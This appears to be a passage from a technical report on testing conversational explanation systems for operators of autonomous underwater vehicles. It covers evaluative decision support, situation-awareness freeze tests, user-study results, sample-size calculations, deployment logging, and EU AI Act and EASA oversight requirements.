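A system can also present the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the operator to choose, instead of recommending a single answer. This approach is called evaluative decision support. The operator would have no recommendation to agree with, so there would be less for a fluent explanation to persuade her of.

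He and colleagues' evaluative chat was a partial version of this, and it failed. The system compared the features behind the person's first decision with those that influenced the model's prediction. If someone had relied on income, for example, the chat might offer to show how income affects the model's predictions. RSR was 0.26, compared with 0.23 in the ordinary preset chat, and neither trust nor appropriate reliance differed significantly. RAIR was slightly lower (0.52 compared with 0.60), so the prompts may have made people a little more reluctant to accept correct advice as well.

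This is weak evidence against the full idea. The chat still gave the model's recommendation and explained how the model had reached it. It didn't set out the case for approving each loan beside the case for refusing it. Someone who learned that the model gave little weight to income learned nothing about the applicant, and could easily have concluded that income didn't matter.

For the vehicle, a fuller version would compare possible causes of the climb. The observations here are invented:

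| Observation | If it is coming up for a GPS fix | If a depth sensor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is climbing | Expected | Expected |
| The position error is 16 metres, and the limit is 15 | Expected | Neither expected nor surprising |
| The two depth sensors differ by 40 metres | Surprising | Expected |
| The climb began just after one depth reading jumped | A coincidence | Expected |

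A fluent answer that used only the first two rows would lead the operator to the wrong cause, even though every sentence in it would be true. The table also shows her the other two rows, and it shows that the climb, which may have seemed to confirm the GPS fix, doesn't favour either cause.

Counting the table's rows would be a mistake, because one strong observation can outweigh several weak ones. The table, like the expert's decision tree behind the vehicle's chat system, may also leave out the real cause, so the operator needs a way to add a cause and have the system check the same observations against it. Reading four rows takes longer than reading one sentence. When time is short, the system could give its recommendation with the strongest observation against it: "Probably a GPS fix, but the depth sensors differ by 40 metres."

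## Testing the explanation dialogue with operators

The only way to find out whether a design helps operators is to test it with them. A table that compares the evidence for two causes looks like a good remedy for undue agreement, but He and colleagues' evaluative chat also looked promising before it was tested.

Designers should run five tests in order, because a failure in one makes the later ones hard to interpret. If operators make bad decisions with a system whose answers nobody has checked, designers can't tell whether the operators misused true answers or followed false ones. The early tests also take up little of the operators' time.

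| Test | Measure | How to take it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system understand the question? | Share of questions it interprets correctly | Feed it questions from incident replays and check the subject, contrast and time it settles on | A confident answer to a different question |
| Is the answer true to the system? | Share of answers that match the records and the real cause | Plant a known fault in a simulator and ask about its effects | "A GPS fix", when the cause is the planted fault |
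| Does the operator understand more? | Correct answers about the situation and correct predictions | Freeze the simulation, then present new cases | She can repeat the explanation but not predict what the vehicle will do |
| Are decisions better? | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong recommendations | Run simulated missions with and without the dialogue | She agrees more often but catches fewer of the machine's mistakes |
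| Is the cost acceptable? | Time to decide, workload and events missed elsewhere | Timestamps, ratings and a second vehicle to watch | The right decision comes too late |

### Checking the answers before the operator sees them

The interpretation test should include follow-up questions in their original order, as well as questions that contain misspellings, rest on false premises or fall outside the system's scope. Confident answers to the wrong question do the most harm, so researchers should count them separately from requests for clarification.

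An engineer can test whether answers are true by making the reading from one of the simulated vehicle's depth sensors jump by 40 metres, which causes the vehicle to climb. When asked why the vehicle is climbing, the system should name the depth reading. The engineer can confirm the cause by running the same mission without the fault, which should remove the climb. The test also needs climbs with ordinary causes, because otherwise a system that always gave a sensor fault as the cause would pass.

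A short test with no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If *n* independent answers contain no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred correct answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3 per cent, and lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300.

### Freezing the simulation

The standard test of situation awareness is the freeze technique, and Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An operator supervises a simulated mission that stops without warning. Every screen goes blank, including the chat, and she answers a few questions from memory before the mission resumes. The researchers score her answers against the simulator's record.

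The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. For the underwater vehicles, they might be:

- **Perceiving:** How deep is vehicle A, to within 5 metres?
- **Comprehending:** Why is it climbing?
- **Projecting:** Will it surface within 200 metres of the ship?

The freezes have to come at unpredictable times and the questions have to vary, or operators will memorise the depth in case they are asked for it. A question can also act as a hint. An operator asked whether the two depth sensors agree will check them as soon as the screens return, so researchers should save that question until after she has made the decision they are studying.

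The screens are blank during this test, whereas participants in the test of MIRIAM seem to have been able to look up the answers. But the technique partly measures memory, and an operator who knows where to find a depth doesn't need to remember it. Researchers can also ask her questions with the screens on and time her answers. A slow answer suggests that she had to search.

### Predicting what the machine will do

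A freeze measures what the operator knows about the current mission. To test her mental model, researchers describe situations she hasn't seen and ask what the vehicle will do. They need to ask some of these questions before she sees any explanation, because an experienced operator may already predict much of the behaviour. They also need to include situations where the obvious guess is wrong.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, used a prediction test to compare a dialogue with a written report. They recruited 200 people online, mostly with little or moderate knowledge of machine learning. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, occupation and investment outcome. The experiment had three phases:

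1. **Intuition:** Participants judged the income of ten people without seeing any predictions or explanations.
2. **Learning:** They guessed the outcome for a person, then saw the model's prediction and explanations of it. Next they made a prediction for a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted. They did this ten times.
3. **Final test:** They predicted how the model would classify the ten people from the first phase, again without help.

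In the static condition, participants got a report with every available explanation. In the interactive condition, they clicked on questions from a fixed list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. They could ask which attributes mattered most or least and how strongly each one counted. They could also ask what would change the prediction or leave it the same, what would happen if one attribute changed, and how an attribute's values were distributed in the data.

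The researchers analysed the results of 107 people, 54 with the static report and 53 with the interactive dialogue, and adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each case. The groups didn't differ significantly in intuition (p = 0.39), but the interactive group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the interactive group would outscore one from the static group about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups didn't differ. The groups didn't differ significantly in their predictions during the learning phase, how well they thought they understood the model, or their confidence in their final predictions.

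The comparison is fairer than most because both groups had access to the same explanations. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that choosing a question makes people think harder about the answer. The report's length may also have discouraged people, in which case a shorter report might work as well as a dialogue.

The experiment's main weakness is that it excluded 93 people. Some hadn't finished, had rushed or had failed attention checks. Others had justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random attribute that the explanations always ranked as least important. People in this second group may have been careless, but they may also have misunderstood the explanations, which is what the experiment was meant to measure. If one condition had more of them, excluding them could have changed the result.

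The final test also resembled the training, since the cases in the learning phase were variations on the same ten people. An earlier trial with 80 computer science students used less similar cases, and the students struggled to apply what they had learned. The result therefore doesn't show how well people would predict the model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, where an operator would most need to predict it. It also doesn't show whether they would know when to overrule the model, because the experiment didn't separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

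#### What the better participants asked

Within the interactive group, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people with the highest final scores and the 15 with the lowest. They describe these as the top and bottom 15 per cent, but 15 of 53 is 28 per cent. The high scorers typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then explored individual attributes, asking more often than the low scorers what would happen if one changed. The low scorers more often started with that what-if question, without first getting an overview, and their dialogues were shorter.

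Across the group, people who asked more about individual attributes tended to have higher final scores (a correlation of 0.51). This could mean that such questions teach people more, or that attentive people ask more of them. The finding also depends on the analysis. In the preprint, Mindlin and colleagues compared people by how much they had improved, didn't separate general questions from attribute-specific ones, and reported no such correlation. Researchers could test whether these questions help people learn by telling half of the participants in a new experiment to start with the overview and then explore single attributes.

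#### How rare such tests are

*Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of dialogue-based explanation, selected from 1,339 records. Most were about toy problems, and only one had tested its system with an objective task. In that study, by Sklar and Azhar, people played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations didn't significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the participants felt they needed to ask for one. The review found no system that could check whether it had achieved the aim of the dialogue.

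The review's literature search took place in February 2023, so it misses most experiments with language models. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a broader review of 48 user studies of interactive explanations, also describes the evidence for their benefits as unclear.

### Why ratings are no substitute

Asking operators whether they liked a system is much easier than freezing a simulator, but in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment a questionnaire would have missed the difference between the groups, since both felt they understood the model about equally well. Ratings of individual questions would have been misleading. High and low scorers alike rated the question about changing one attribute as the least useful, although the high scorers had used it the most, so a designer who relied on those ratings might have removed it.

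Trust can also rise when it shouldn't, as it did with the failing agent in Singh and colleagues' experiment, so a trust rating is informative only when compared with how often the machine was right.

Ratings and comments still help answer other questions, such as whether operators will open the chat or which button confuses them. Researchers should collect these ratings and comments after the objective tests, so that thinking about trust doesn't change how an operator behaves during the mission.

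### Decisions and their cost

In the decision test, researchers need to count operators' responses to right and wrong recommendations separately, as RAIR and RSR do. If operators wouldn't record a first judgement in real work, researchers can skip that step and compare how often operators with and without the dialogue accept the same wrong recommendation.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index. After each mission, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, her own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The simple version averages the six ratings. In the weighted version, she also compares the factors in all 15 possible pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The researchers multiply each rating by the number of times she picked that factor, add the results and divide by 15.

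An operator's rating after a 30-minute mission may barely reflect 40 seconds in which she couldn't cope. Researchers can detect such moments by giving her something else to monitor. For example, while she questions the system about vehicle A, they can make vehicle B's battery drain unusually fast and time how long she takes to notice. A dialogue that improves her decision about A but delays her response to B by 90 seconds may make the whole operation less safe. Researchers should decide how much delay is acceptable before they see the results, because they may be tempted to excuse a long delay once they know the benefits.

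### A fair comparison

A sound experiment compares the dialogue with the best display operators could have without it. For the underwater vehicle, the display should show the plan step, both depth readings, the position error with its limit, and the predicted path with nearby ships. One group uses this display alone, a second uses it with a fixed explanation, and a third uses it with the dialogue. Any information available through the dialogue must also be available to the other groups, for example through a menu. Otherwise a better result could come from the extra information, as it may have in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment.

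The participants should be trained operators who have practised with their version until they use it fluently. The missions should run at normal speed with real deadlines and other work to do. If a mission pauses while the operator types, the experiment will favour the dialogue.

Some recommendations must be wrong, and the proportion affects the overall result. Suppose the dialogue raises correct decisions from 90 to 95 per cent when the machine is right, but lowers them from 60 to 40 per cent when it is wrong:

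| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Correct without dialogue | Correct with dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| 2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |

The dialogue seems to make almost no difference when many recommendations are wrong. When a realistic 2 per cent are wrong, it seems to help, although operators miss 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations with the dialogue and 40 per cent without it. Researchers usually have to include more wrong recommendations than occur in real work, because they would otherwise see too few. They should report the results for correct and wrong recommendations separately and calculate the overall result for the real proportion, taking into account that one missed mistake may lead to the loss of a vehicle. Frequent mistakes also make operators more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment may underestimate over-reliance.

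### How many operators the test needs

Most experiments with operators are too small to detect moderate differences. Suppose operators decide correctly 70 per cent of the time with the display and 80 per cent with the dialogue. The number of independent answers needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, the chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

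Answers from the same operator aren't independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If each operator gives *m* answers, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers in total as it would if they were independent. *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each person gets them all right or all wrong.

| Answers per operator | *ρ* | Answers per condition | Operators per condition |
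|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 551 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1,073 | 108 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 841 | 43 |

Doubling the session from 10 decisions to 20 reduces the number of operators needed only from 56 to 43. Detecting the same 10-point difference on just the cases where the machine is wrong takes 116 operators per condition, if each operator sees three such cases and *ρ* is 0.1. By comparison, Robb and colleagues had 16 participants in total, and van de Merwe and colleagues had 34 navigators.

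Few organisations have that many operators to spare. If each operator uses both systems, differences between operators matter less and the experiment needs fewer of them, but the researchers must vary the order of the systems and use different incidents each time. Researchers can also limit the experiment to detecting large effects. Detecting a difference between 60 and 80 per cent takes about 79 independent answers per condition. A small experiment can still reveal serious faults, such as a question that every operator misreads, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that two designs are equally safe.

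### What to log after deployment

A system that passed every test can get worse when engineers update the planner or operators use the vehicles for new work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that authorities ask how an organisation will detect degraded performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in use.

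For each question, the log should contain the operator's exact words, how the system interpreted them, the computation it ran, including the data and software version, and the answer it displayed. It should also record what the operator did next and how the situation turned out. Three signs of trouble are fairly easy to find in this log.

Unanswered questions show where the system lacks data or can't interpret a request. Suppose operators ask 400 questions a month, and the system normally fails to answer 5 per cent of them, or 20. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 33, three standard deviations higher, so a month with 40 needs investigating. A fall in the count can also be a bad sign, because operators who have given up on the chat ask no questions.

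If an operator keeps rephrasing a question, that suggests the system answered a different one. Software can flag two similar questions asked within a minute of each other, and a person can read a sample of the flagged pairs to separate rephrased questions from real follow-ups.

The override rate is of little use without data on outcomes. If operators used to override 8 per cent of recommendations and now override 3 per cent, the machine may have improved or they may have stopped checking it. To find out which, reviewers have to examine a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides. If they estimate that 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong, and operators override only 3 per cent, then at least 2 in every 100 recommendations are wrong but accepted. For an override, reviewers can run the machine's plan in a simulator to estimate what would have happened.

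These signs come from operators' behaviour, so they appear only after the problem has reached operators. Engineers should therefore also rerun a fixed set of questions with known answers after each software update. Managers shouldn't use the log to judge individual operators, who may stop asking questions if each one could count against them.

### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

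- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a stop

The article doesn't require a dialogue or set a score that operators must reach, so a one-shot explanation could be enough. But a developer who wants to show that operators can interpret the output would need something like the freeze and prediction tests. A warning in the manual may make an operator aware of over-reliance without helping her resist it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

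In aviation, these requirements come through the sector's own rules, which Article 108 of the Act amends. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still describes the specifications as a proposal.

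EASA's guidance is more specific about explanations than the Act. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for anyone seeking approval of a system. EASA wants explanations to be clear, unambiguous and timed to suit the situation. They must let the user judge whether the machine's decision is appropriate. The user must also be able to get an explanation, or more detail about one, on request. That objective comes closest to requiring a dialogue, although a "More" button might satisfy it.

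Another objective is that explanations must be valid. EASA suggests ways to comply with most of the others but offers none for this one, so applicants have to devise their own test, such as planting faults in a simulator.

The guidance also says that users who trust the system might accept less detail, while those with low trust might want more to build trust and accept the decision. This is risky if applicants treat acceptance as the goal, because trusting users may already be the least likely to check the evidence, as Warren and colleagues' results suggested.

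EASA (2026) has since drafted a third issue, which covers advanced automation with a person who is remote or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August. In Issue 2, EASA had already given the example of someone on the ground managing several unmanned aircraft and stepping in only to override them. EASA expected that person to need an appropriate level of explanation, but left the detailed guidance for later.
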